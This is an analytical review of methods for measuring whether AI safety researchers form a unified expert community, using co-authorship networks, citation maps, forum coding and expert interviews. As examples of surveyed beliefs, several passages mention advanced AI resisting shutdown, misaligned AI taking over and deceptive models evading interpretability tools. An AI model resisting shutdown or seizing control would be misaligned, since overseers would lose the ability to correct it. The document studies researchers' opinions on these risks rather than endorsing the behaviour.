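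*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* applies these measures on a large scale. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from 12 venues for machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They kept the about 11,800 papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords.

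They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and judge whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This reduced the collection to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with it on 109 and 113 of them. (Roytburg and Miller report the two people's agreement with each other as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, a statistic that discounts agreement by luck. But 0.925 is exactly 111 out of 120, so it is probably the raw rate.)

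The language model filtered the papers, but the keywords determined their labels. A paper with only safety keywords was "pure" safety, one with only ethics keywords was "pure" ethics, and anything else was "mixed". The safety list includes the words "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias that mentions testing could count as mixed. So could a paper about jailbreaking a chatbot (a safety keyword) to produce hate speech (an ethics keyword). The network consists of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed, compared with only 9.5% of the papers.

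#### Where the 83.1% comes from

The main result is a homophily of 83.1%, which Roytburg and Miller call the starkest evidence of a schism. They also report 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. An overall rate above both group rates looks like a mistake, but it follows from how they count. Suppose the network has 1,000 links:

| Links | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Safety–safety | 469 |
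| Ethics–ethics | 362 |
| Safety–ethics | 169 |

Safety researchers take part in 638 links, of which 469 (73.5%) stay within safety. Ethics researchers take part in 531, of which 362 (68.2%) stay within ethics. The 169 cross-group links are included in both groups' counts but only once in the overall total, so the overall within-group rate is higher, at 831 out of 1,000 (83.1%).

Safety researchers hold about 55% of the link ends and ethics researchers 45%, so chance would give a homophily of about 51%. Correcting for this gives an assortativity coefficient of about 0.66, which is high. Newman found 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco and 0.59 for American college football fixtures, where teams mostly play others in their regional conference.

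#### What happened to the mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated the 2,328 mixed authors in this calculation. The arithmetic above works only if every linked author belongs to one of two groups, and it reproduces, to within rounding, all four overall rates that they report after removing the authors with the most links. So they either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

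Roytburg and Miller's text suggests that they left out mixed authors, since it describes the collaborators as "exclusively focused" on one field. But under their own labelling rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the paper would have to be pure safety for one of them to keep the label and pure ethics for the other. Leaving out mixed authors would therefore give a homophily of 100%. More likely, Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the field that their keywords favoured, or used a looser rule than the one they describe. In that case, many of the authors included in the 83.1% figure write about both subjects.

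Even with a clear rule, a related problem would remain. The labels come from the same papers as the links, so writing a paper together makes two people's labels more likely to match. In a hypothetical field, half of the papers are about safety and half about ethics, and people choose topics and co-authors at random. Each paper has two authors, everyone writes two papers with different people, and a coin toss decides the label of anyone who wrote one of each. An author of a given safety paper has a 3/4 chance of getting the safety label: 1/2 because the other paper may also be about safety, plus 1/4 from the coin toss. Two co-authors then have the same label with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though they chose each other at random.

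Shuffling the authors' labels, as Roytburg and Miller did, doesn't remove this effect from the comparison. The shuffled homophily in the imaginary field would be 50%, so the 62.5% would look like a real preference. They could fix this by shuffling the papers' labels and then working out the authors' labels again.

Their second network avoids the problem because it links papers that share an author, and a paper's label doesn't depend on who wrote it. Homophily there is 71.2% overall, 61.6% for ethics papers and 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the links from safety papers lead to ethics papers. The same calculation puts chance homophily at about 52% and assortativity at 0.40, which still shows a tendency for papers to link to others on the same side. Prolific researchers distort this network, since one person with 40 papers creates 780 links, but 0.40 is probably a better guide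 to the divide than 0.66.

### Who connects the two sides

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers run through a small group of authors with many co-authors. The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors is about 46 people.

| Share of safety–ethics paths through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
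| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

They take the 58.0% as a sign that exchange between the fields depends on a few brokers. But when the "safety" and "ethics" labels are assigned at random, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths, so only about 5 points are related to the divide. Of the rest, 38 points appear in any network where some people have many more co-authors than others, and 15 come from the way the links are arranged. Newman found similar "funnelling" in physics, where on average 64% of the shortest paths to a scientist ran through a single one of their collaborators.

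The abstract, including in the version published in July 2026, attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers. The closest figure in the results, 88.1%, is for authors rather than papers.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection is unusually fragile looks wrong. Removing the 100 authors with the most links reduces the share of paths through the top 1% to zero in the real network and in both null models, presumably because those 100 include nearly everyone in the top 1%. Removing 200 authors lowers the share through the top 5% by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. They write that the real network declines much faster than the null models, but in their table it declines more slowly.

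The distances between researchers also give less clear evidence of separation than the homophily does. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which is evidence of some separation. But the figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so a typical ethics researcher is slightly closer to the safety field than to the rest of their own. Within seven steps, the gap between the cross-group figure and the average of the two within-group figures is one percentage point, which could be chance.

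These results concern the boundary between safety and ethics. They don't show whether safety researchers are themselves divided into camps, which bears more directly on whether they form one body of experts.

### A canon of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, by two doctoral students in social science at Columbia University, studies the safety field through a corpus of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. The students built the corpus by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked the list against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

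More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component. The most central institutions in the institutional network are mostly universities, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most papers but are much less central. The students conclude that AI safety resembles a "trading zone", in which institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy. This is relevant to the study of shared beliefs because people can trade without agreeing on much.

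#### How large papers create connection

The students say that they used Newman's weight, which they give as 1/√(n − 1). The original has no square root. Pepe (2011), in *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*, also uses it without one. The difference is small for short author lists and large for long ones:

| Authors on a paper | Weight per link, Newman | Weight per link, students | Total weight, Newman | Total weight, students |
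| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 5 | 15 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 50.5 | 505 |

Under Newman's rule, each author contributes a total weight of 1 per joint paper, however many co-authors there are. Under the students' square-root formula, each author of the 101-person paper contributes 10. The students wanted to prevent papers with many authors from overwhelming the network, but this one paper adds as much weight as 505 two-author papers.

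Correcting the formula wouldn't change the figure of 95%, however, because weights don't affect whether people are connected. A paper with 101 authors puts 101 people into one component even if each link has almost no weight. The students' corpus has at least nine authors per paper on average. If two of its papers had 100 authors each and shared one, they would connect 199 people, or 11% of the total. The students could check how much large papers matter by dropping any with more than, say, 20 authors and recalculating the figure.

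Their search method also adds connections. If they found ten papers by looking up one prominent researcher, and each paper had nine other authors who appear nowhere else, those papers alone would form a component of 91 people.

This measure depends heavily on which papers are collected, as results from other fields show. The largest component held between 57% and 93% of authors in Newman's networks, and he suspected that the lowest figure, for computer science, reflected gaps in the database. In *Evaluating a European knowledge hub on climate change in agriculture*, which gathered papers through a literature search, the share was between 48% and 65%. The 95% in AI safety may therefore reflect how people choose a canon more than how united the field is.

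#### Movers and institutions

*What holds AI safety together?* reports that fewer than 10% of authors in its corpus had different affiliations on different papers, but that they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. It infers that people who move between universities and companies hold the field together. Part of this association is automatic, because someone with only one paper in the corpus can't have different affiliations on different papers and must have a betweenness of zero. Their betweenness is zero because all of their co-authors are directly linked to one another. Comparing authors who had different affiliations with other authors of two or more papers would show how much of the association remains.

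The students report an assortativity of 0.087 for institutions, apparently by type, such as university or company. If universities held 60% of the link ends, companies 25% and non-profits 15%, chance would put 44.5% of links within the same type, and an assortativity of 0.087 would raise that to about 49%. Institutions seem to collaborate across sectors almost as often as they would by chance. This supports the claim that cross-sector work is common, but it fits less well with the students' description of dense clusters of the same type, which would normally raise the coefficient.

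#### Objections and replies

The students asked readers to check the corpus, and most of the objections were about its size. One reader noted that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the lists kept by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another suggested comparing the corpus with a much larger, less selective one. The students agreed that this check was important and planned to do it. They had considered using explicit criteria from the start, but worried that keywords would misrepresent such a fragmented field. That worry was reasonable, given the false-positive rates in Roytburg and Miller's first filter.

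A reader also suspected that universities might look so central because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students added that fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, in which case a paper that grew out of a non-profit programme would count as university work. They promised to check how often this happens.

The most fundamental objection was that the corpus reflects what a few forums, one research centre and two teachers of AI safety treat as important. The students replied that every purposive sample reflects someone's judgment. That is true, but it is still a problem for measuring unity, because people who appear on the same reading lists are probably more likely to know and work with one another. The same reader recommended adding citations, and noted that about 5,000 papers had cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is in the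 corpus. The students had considered this but found citations harder to interpret than joint papers. They also found it hard to adjust for older papers having had more time to be cited.

### Three ways to use citations

Citations can link papers whose authors have never worked together. There are three common methods:

| Method | What links two papers | When the link forms | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
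| Direct citation | One cites the other | When the later paper appears | The later paper may be an attack |
| Co-citation | A third paper cites both | At any time afterwards | The third paper may contrast them |
| Bibliographic coupling | Both cite the same earlier work | When the later of the two appears | They may draw opposite lessons from it |

Co-citation can link works that belong to the same debate but disagree. Roytburg and Miller, for example, cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, as representatives of opposing traditions. A co-citation map would count this as a small piece of evidence that the two works belong together.

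Co-citation also favours established work. *A Scientometric Review of Rasch Measurement*, for example, kept only the 50 most-cited items in each time slice. This makes a map readable, but it could leave out most of the recent literature in a field as young as AI safety.

*Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* calls shared references perhaps the most direct expression of scholarly consensus, and therefore relies on bibliographic coupling. It sampled papers published at almost the same time, so that later authors couldn't copy references from earlier ones. This precaution would work less well in AI safety, where many researchers read one another's drafts and forum posts. Shared references are also better evidence of a common reading list than of common conclusions. A researcher who thinks that advanced AI will resist shutdown and one who thinks the idea is confused could cite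 the same ten papers.

#### Watching divisions fade

A more ambitious approach follows citation networks over time. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman reasoned that a disputed literature should split into communities that mostly cite their own members, and that this split should weaken as consensus forms. They measured the split by its modularity, which resembles assortativity except that a program finds the groups by searching for the division of the network that keeps the most links within groups, compared with chance. They tested the idea on questions scientists now regard as settled, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does.

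In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman stress that the procedure needs no expert judgment. They distinguish literatures that settle one question and move on to new ones, such as climate research, from those that keep returning to the same questions without settling them, such as smoking research in the 1950s. In a third pattern, seen in work on autism and vaccines, researchers keep responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

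*Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), by Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, objects that the method treats citations as friendly links and a lack of citations as disagreement. Both assumptions seem doubtful for AI safety, because critics cite work they reject and people who agree may work on unrelated topics.

Modularity can also rise for reasons unrelated to disagreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* measured it for two decades of papers in two HIV/AIDS journals, linked by shared references. Modularity generally increased, although the field was advancing rapidly. Specialisation is a plausible explanation, since virologists and social scientists who agree about HIV still need different literatures. Modularity then fell sharply after the journals began to put discipline-like labels on their articles, and a sudden rise in consensus is an unlikely explanation for that fall.

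In AI safety, the method would probably work best on a narrow factual question with its own literature, such as whether a particular training method removes deceptive behaviour. A map of the whole field would not distinguish between researchers who disagree and researchers who work on different topics.

### Maps of the literature

Citation maps of AI safety already exist, though their makers wanted to describe research activity, not beliefs. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has grouped the scientific literature into clusters of papers connected by citations. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, it looked for clusters on three subjects:

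1. Robustness, meaning work on systems that usually perform well but fail in some circumstances.
2. Interpretability.
3. Reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one.

CSET used the clusters to study growth, activity by country and influential papers. Because it chose the three areas in advance, its map can't show whether AI safety is a single field. The map also covers only technical work. An engineer who defends image classifiers against deliberate attacks would belong to the robustness area but might never have thought about AI causing human extinction.

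*The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers a broader range of work. It estimates that about 30,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research, and that the number grew by 315% over the period. The average article had 33 citations, about twice the average for AI as a whole. Prominent clusters in this literature include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, so many of the authors would count as ethics or security researchers elsewhere.

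In ETO's national figures, Americans contributed to 40% of the articles and Chinese authors to 12%, though Chinese authors contributed to 20% of the most-cited tenth. The count leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, along with anything that isn't public. A citation map that missed work published only in Chinese could make the international field look more unified than it is, because the missing authors may read and cite a different literature.

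The most recent map, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers using word frequencies, automatic sorting by topic and hand coding rather than citations. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to safety, so the safety papers came mostly from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers, and partly from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025).

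The two literatures differ in the ways one would expect. Ethics papers write about injustice and facial recognition, and safety papers about catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven concerns that appear in both:

- a lack of interpretability
- poorly specified requirements and capabilities
- reproducibility and benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of transparency about data
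- systems that meet data unlike their training data
- malicious use

This overlap complicates Roytburg and Miller's account, because two groups can study the same problem without writing papers together. Still, groups that share a concern may view it differently. On governance, for instance, the ethics papers mainly cover who is liable for harm, while the safety papers cover how to keep systems reliable.

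The wording of the two literatures has also become more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers' growing use of AI writing tools could have caused some of this. One literature is defined by conference and the other largely by employer, so part of any difference between them could reflect a difference between academic and company writing. The choice of sources also matters in the earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, which covered mainly peer-reviewed papers and concluded from their vocabulary that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety. A corpus of forum posts would probably have led to a different conclusion.

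### From links to beliefs

Roytburg and Miller offer two explanations for why the safety and ethics communities are separate. Early in their paper they suggest that deep tensions over risk, evidence and moral priorities cause the divide. At the end they suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields share themes. Either could be true, but co-authorship data can't show which. People may write few papers together because they disagree, or because they work in different buildings and attend different conferences.

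A partial test would be to calculate assortativity for several traits in the same network, as *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) did for researchers' university, department, position and country of origin. If safety researchers mostly work with people at their own institution, and institutions tend to specialise in safety or ethics, much of the homophily could come from the workplace. The investigator could then check whether people at institutions with both safety and ethics researchers still prefer co-authors from their own side.

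The lack of a joint paper is also weak evidence of distance between two researchers. Pepe asked authors at a research centre with five member universities which of the others they had met in person and would greet if they bumped into them. The centre's co-authorship network had 1,747 links, and its acquaintance network had 4,805. Many of these ties were slight, since people rarely or never communicated with nearly half of the acquaintances for whom they gave details. Still, they knew many colleagues with whom they had never published. AI safety researchers may well know even more, because they meet at events and argue on forums.

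Co-authors can disagree, especially on papers with long author lists, since some contributors may have supplied data or code and had little influence on the text.

Company secrecy distorts these networks. Researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI may need permission to publish, and some of their work never appears. Joint projects with outsiders are presumably more likely to be published than internal ones, because a university partner usually wants a publication, so companies could look more open to collaboration than they are. On the other hand, a company team that talks to outsiders every week but publishes nothing would look isolated. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, a major outlet for safety research at companies and non-profits, for reasons including the lack of peer review and the risk of counting a paper twice. As a result, their data only covers safety researchers who publish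 at conferences.

Even a densely connected network would be ambiguous evidence that a consensus is trustworthy. Newman noticed that the shortest path between two well-known network scientists who knew each other ran partly through people outside their field. He thought this was probably a good sign, because it suggested that researchers had come from different scientific "camps" and were more likely to express independent opinions than variations on one doctrine. By that reasoning, agreement among AI safety researchers should count less as separate confirmation if their network is tightly connected.

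To find out whether links reflect beliefs, an investigator could survey the people in the network, as Pepe did for acquaintance. The survey could ask a few hundred authors of safety papers to rate some causal claims, and the investigator could then compare the answers of co-authors with those of people who have similar jobs but have never written together. A link is usable only if both people respond. At Pepe's response rate of 49%, about 24% of the links, or roughly 420 in a network the size of his, would be usable if co-authors decided independently whether to take part. This should be enough to detect a moderate tendency for co-authors to agree. To find out whether they influenced each other or chose each other because they already agreed, the investigator would have to repeat the survey and look at pairs who began to work together between the two surveys.

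## Reading forums and interviews for common beliefs

Much of the argument among AI safety researchers never reaches the papers in these networks. It appears on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong that restricts who can post. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. A forum post shows more about beliefs than a co-authorship link does, because its author usually states an opinion and gives reasons for it. But a few posts show only what a few people think, and there are too many posts to read them all closely.

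### From posts to topics

One solution is to have a computer sort the posts before anyone reads them:

1. Collect the posts, with their authors, dates and scores. The investigator has to decide whether to include comments, where much of the disagreement takes place.
2. Remove duplicates. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, and authors often repost an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. To catch edited copies, the investigator can compare every run of five consecutive words. If two posts have 1,000 different runs each and share 900, the overlap is 900 out of 1,100, or 82%, and they are almost certainly versions of one essay.
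3. Cut out long quotations, or the program will credit authors with the words of their opponents.
4. Turn each post into numbers and group similar posts.
5. Read a sample from each group and give the group a name.

Topic modeling is one of two common ways to carry out the fourth step. A topic model treats each post as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. If a post is 70% about interpretability and 30% about governance, and "neuron" makes up 2% of the words in the first topic and none in the second, the model predicts that 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%, of the post's words will be "neuron". The program infers the topics that would best explain the words in all the posts.

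The alternative is embedding, in which a language model converts each post into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that posts with similar content get similar lists. A clustering program such as k-means then picks a set number of central points and assigns each post to the nearest one. It moves each point to the middle of its posts, then repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing.

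Both methods identify the topics people discuss but not the claims they make about them. "Interpretability tools will catch deceptive models" and "Interpretability tools will never catch deceptive models" contain almost the same words, and an embedding would probably place them close together. A cluster of 500 posts about deception could come from 500 people who agree or from two opposing camps of 250.

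In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) used text embeddings and k-means to sort alignment writing from forums and research papers into five clusters, which they named agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They found that the field was growing quickly, and that its subfields had different prominent researchers and ways of communicating. A classifier they trained on the collection could also find relevant articles they had missed.

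K-means produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, so these results don't show that the field has exactly five parts. Kirchner and colleagues also caution that similar text doesn't imply a shared research agenda. They wanted to make the field easier for young researchers to enter, and a map of topics suits that purpose. The map is now mainly of historical interest. It dates from June 2022, before ChatGPT, and has no separate cluster for evaluations, which were among the favourite approaches of AE Studio's respondents two years later.

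### Coding claims by hand

Finding out what authors assert requires reading their posts, because a topic model would group posts about the same claim together whether or not their authors endorse it. The investigator writes a codebook that lists claims and gives rules for recognising them, and coders apply it to each post. For the claim that advanced AI systems will resist being shut down, they might record whether the author asserts it, denies it, discusses it without taking a side or reports someone else's view.

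Coders also need a way to handle words with several meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends that researchers who use the term "AI alignment" identify what they are aligning and how they would measure success. Coders could record both answers instead of the term.

Two people should code the same posts independently, to check that the rules are clear. Suppose they read 100 posts and decide whether each one asserts the claim about shutdown:

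| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coder says yes | 12 | 8 |
| First coder says no | 4 | 76 |

They agree on 88 posts, but most posts don't mention shutdown, so two coders who nearly always said "no" would agree often without reading anything. The first coder says "yes" to 20% of posts and the second to 16%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would say "yes" to 0.20 × 0.16, or 3.2%, and both would say "no" to 0.80 × 0.84, or 67.2%. They would therefore agree on 70.4% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

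kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here, 0.59 describes the agreement better than 88% does, because both coders found the claim in only 12 of the 24 posts where at least one did. A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right, since two people who misunderstand the field's jargon in the same way can agree perfectly.

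Recent studies have hand-coded alignment papers, though not forum posts. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) began with 37,260 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and found 1,089 with at least two keyword matches. Annotators read 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 (63%) focused on alignment, so keywords alone would have let in much unrelated work. They also described each paper's alignment target in their own words, which initially produced 25 labels. A topic model then helped identify broader themes. This combination seems sensible, since people decide what each paper is about and the model can reveal patterns they may have missed.

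*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) scored 94 influential papers by hand on their philosophical positions to describe the dominant view of value in AI research. The selection started from four "seed papers" with more than 1,000 citations each. All four are about training AI systems on human preferences or demonstrations, so the choice of seeds could partly determine which view looks dominant. The scoring rubric also came from the researchers' own criticisms of the field, so coders who don't share those criticisms would provide a useful check.

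#### A language model as coder

A language model can apply a codebook to far more posts than people can, but small error rates matter when a claim is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 authors assert that AI will resist shutdown. The model recognises 90% of them and wrongly attributes the claim to 10% of the other 900. It will report 90 + 90 = 180 authors, or 18%, when the true share is 10%. An investigator who has measured both error rates on a hand-coded sample can correct the result:

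true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate) = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10

The correction works only if the error rates are the same in the full collection as in the sample, and they might not be. A language model has probably seen these forums in training, so it could recognise a well-known author and attribute that person's usual opinions to a post that doesn't express them. Removing names would help a little. Running the same model twice is not a substitute for a second coder, because it may make the same mistakes both times.

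Investigators should also report agreement between the model and human coders after correcting for chance. Roytburg and Miller report agreement of 0.925, which is probably a raw rate. If each coder had called 80% of the papers relevant, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa, the corrected figure, would be about 0.77.

### Who writes the posts

Even if investigators code every post correctly, their results describe only the people who post. A few of those people can dominate the results if investigators count posts instead of authors. Suppose five authors write 40 posts each and 100 others write two each. The five prolific authors assert a claim in every post, and so do 30 of the others. The claim then appears in 260 of 400 posts (65%), but only 35 of 105 authors (33%) have made it. Counting each author once corrects this overcounting, but it doesn't remove the influence that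 a prolific author may have had on everyone else.

Voting affects which posts people see. On LessWrong, votes from users with high scores count for more, and popular posts stay visible for longer. An investigator who collects only the 500 highest-scoring posts is therefore studying what active voters like. LessWrong also lets people vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which provides some information about readers who never write. But voters choose which comments to vote on, and they can see how others have voted.

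Moderators can also change the apparent level of agreement without changing anyone's mind. They may reject a post because it repeats a basic objection that regular users have answered many times. This probably improves the discussion, but someone who finds the usual answer unconvincing may leave. An investigator could look for such people among accounts that stopped posting and ask why they stopped.

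Many researchers read the forums without posting. Some have no time, some think a colleague has already made their point, and some may not want to argue publicly with someone who could later review their grant application. Company researchers may need permission to publish posts as well as papers, and may not want to criticise their employer. Their absence matters most on the subjects they know best, such as whether the companies' safety tests work.

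### Forums as part of a culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, studies how people in the field build a community and produce knowledge, without counting claims. It covers four "sites": online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. The journal First Monday published it in a special issue on AI and power, which Hendrix (2024) introduces in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

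Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one coherent epistemic community. An interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, brought them together. Career advice brings people in, forums give them a common vocabulary, and prizes and grants reward work on the problems the community considers important. Members then take these ideas into companies, universities and governments.

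This conclusion sounds stronger than the survey evidence allows, but much of the difference comes from how Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community. Citing Schopmans (2022), they require clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas also requires shared causal beliefs and a common policy enterprise. A field could therefore meet Ahmed and colleagues' definition even though Clarke and colleagues found wide disagreement about how an AI catastrophe would happen.

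Ahmed and colleagues' method is good at showing how people might come to share beliefs. Unlike a questionnaire, it can trace an idea from a reading group to a forum and then to a research agenda, but it can't show how many researchers accept the idea. They also chose not to study parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth. Many academic fields have prizes, career advice and trusted insiders, so without a comparison it is hard to say which of these practices are distinctive to AI safety. Their choice of sites also limits who is represented, much as a narrow sampling frame would. A safety researcher at a university who ignores the forums and competitions would hardly appear.

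Navaie calls the study an ethnography and takes from it a concern about "epistemic monoculture", in which a close-knit group with its own jargon stops hearing outside criticism. The study gives reasons to think this could happen, but finding out whether it has would require measuring how people's opinions change after they join the group.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives some evidence on how much each site influences people. In a 2023 survey it reports, 329 respondents listed their top four influences without choosing from a menu. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Only 4% listed LessWrong and 3% the Effective Altruism Forum. These results support the emphasis on career advice more than the emphasis on forums. However, 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and many people will have read it on LessWrong. The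 exact percentages also depend on a coder's judgment, because the answers were sorted by hand into categories that the post calls "somewhat subjectively decided".

According to Princeton CITP, Ahmed and her colleagues also began a second project on the work practices of alignment researchers. Watching researchers decide whether an experiment has worked would give more direct evidence of shared tests of validity than reading what they post about it.

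#### Expert frames

Schopmans's 2022 paper, *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat*, is about expert frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasise a particular problem, cause and remedy. One expert may present a chatbot as a source of discrimination that regulators should audit, while another presents it as an early warning about systems that nobody will be able to control. Coding frames is useful for applying Haas's criteria because it keeps a person's causal claims together with the related values and policies.

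Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly?*, argues that experts helped make AI something for governments to regulate jointly, and that several epistemic communities competed to define it. This is compatible with the account by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied a single community. Neither approach measures how much members of a community differ.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines three manifesto-like works, one each for people worried about existential risk, "accelerationists" who want AI to advance quickly, and critical scholars who focus on present harms. Close reading can bring out the assumptions in each work. But with one text per group, the study can't show disagreement within a group, and a manifesto's author is probably more certain than the average member. Reading 20 randomly chosen authors from each group would show whether these assumptions divide people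 so neatly.

### Seventeen interviews

Interviews can reach people who don't post. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the safety organisation FAR.AI published in May 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them for seniority, for variety in opinions and backgrounds, and because he could easily track them down. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that he had a standard list of questions but could depart from it. He asked:

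- what the first human-level AI would look like, and when it would arrive;
- whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how, and with what probability;
- what the safety community would have done in a world where it prevented such a catastrophe;
- which research or other activity would reduce the risk most, and whether it could backfire;
- what big mistakes the community had made.

McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. The table shows some of his counts, and the last column gives the remainder out of 17.

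| View | For | Against | No clear position reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| AI will improve extremely fast once it can do AI research | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Misaligned AI could take over | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent catastrophe | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| The world should slow AI development | 3 | 1 | 13 |
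| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 | 9 |

Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common account of how a catastrophe would happen, and mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering neural networks) was the most popular research direction. But some respondents explicitly opposed each, and McLean found more opposition to standard views than he had expected. Respondents did not agree on the field's mistakes. They mentioned too much theoretical argument, insularity, support for leading AI companies and neglect of policy. One complaint was that the field had pushed for an unhelpful pause, although three respondents wanted development to slow down.

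#### Why 17 people can't give a percentage

At least seven of the 17 respondents accepted the takeover story, but this doesn't mean that 41% of safety researchers expect an AI takeover. McLean warns against this kind of mistake because he didn't discuss every subject with everyone, so people who didn't express a view may still hold it. Two respondents rejected the takeover story, so anywhere from seven to 15 of the 17 (41% to 88%) could accept it.

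The sample is also small and not random. Even if McLean had chosen 17 people at random and all of them had answered, seven in favour would give a 95% interval of about 22% to 64% for the share of the field in favour. He looked for a variety of opinions, which probably makes unusual views seem more common than they are.

A small sample is much better for finding out which views exist than for estimating how common they are. If 10% of researchers hold a view, the chance that at least one of 17 randomly chosen people holds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or 83%. Choosing people for variety should increase that chance, although McLean's sample still included nobody from MIRI.

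The counts are also weak because they depend on one person's interpretation. For a chart of how many major breakthroughs human-level AI would require, McLean asked some respondents directly and inferred the others' answers "from the vibe of the conversation". Elsewhere, he writes that six respondents wanted to spread a safety mindset among AI developers, then refers to "those 7". He acknowledges that the work is informal and calls it his own qualitative interpretation. A second coder with access to transcripts could have caught the inconsistency and checked the inferences.

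#### What a rating scale would miss

Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%. If the two don't overlap, her total is 6%, close to the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Someone who gave 6% to takeover alone would give the same answer in that survey but might want very different policies. Belrose favours open-source AI because it would prevent an elite from controlling the technology, while another respondent considered the misuse of open-source models an existential threat.

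Opinions on slowing AI were also hard to reduce to a score. Ben Cottier wanted more time because he was not optimistic that researchers would soon find a good alignment strategy. Alex Turner would also have preferred AI to progress more slowly on its own, but he opposed proposals for a pause because he thought they were a panicked response to baseless technical scenarios. Turner would have had to choose which half of AE Studio's statement about "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI to answer.

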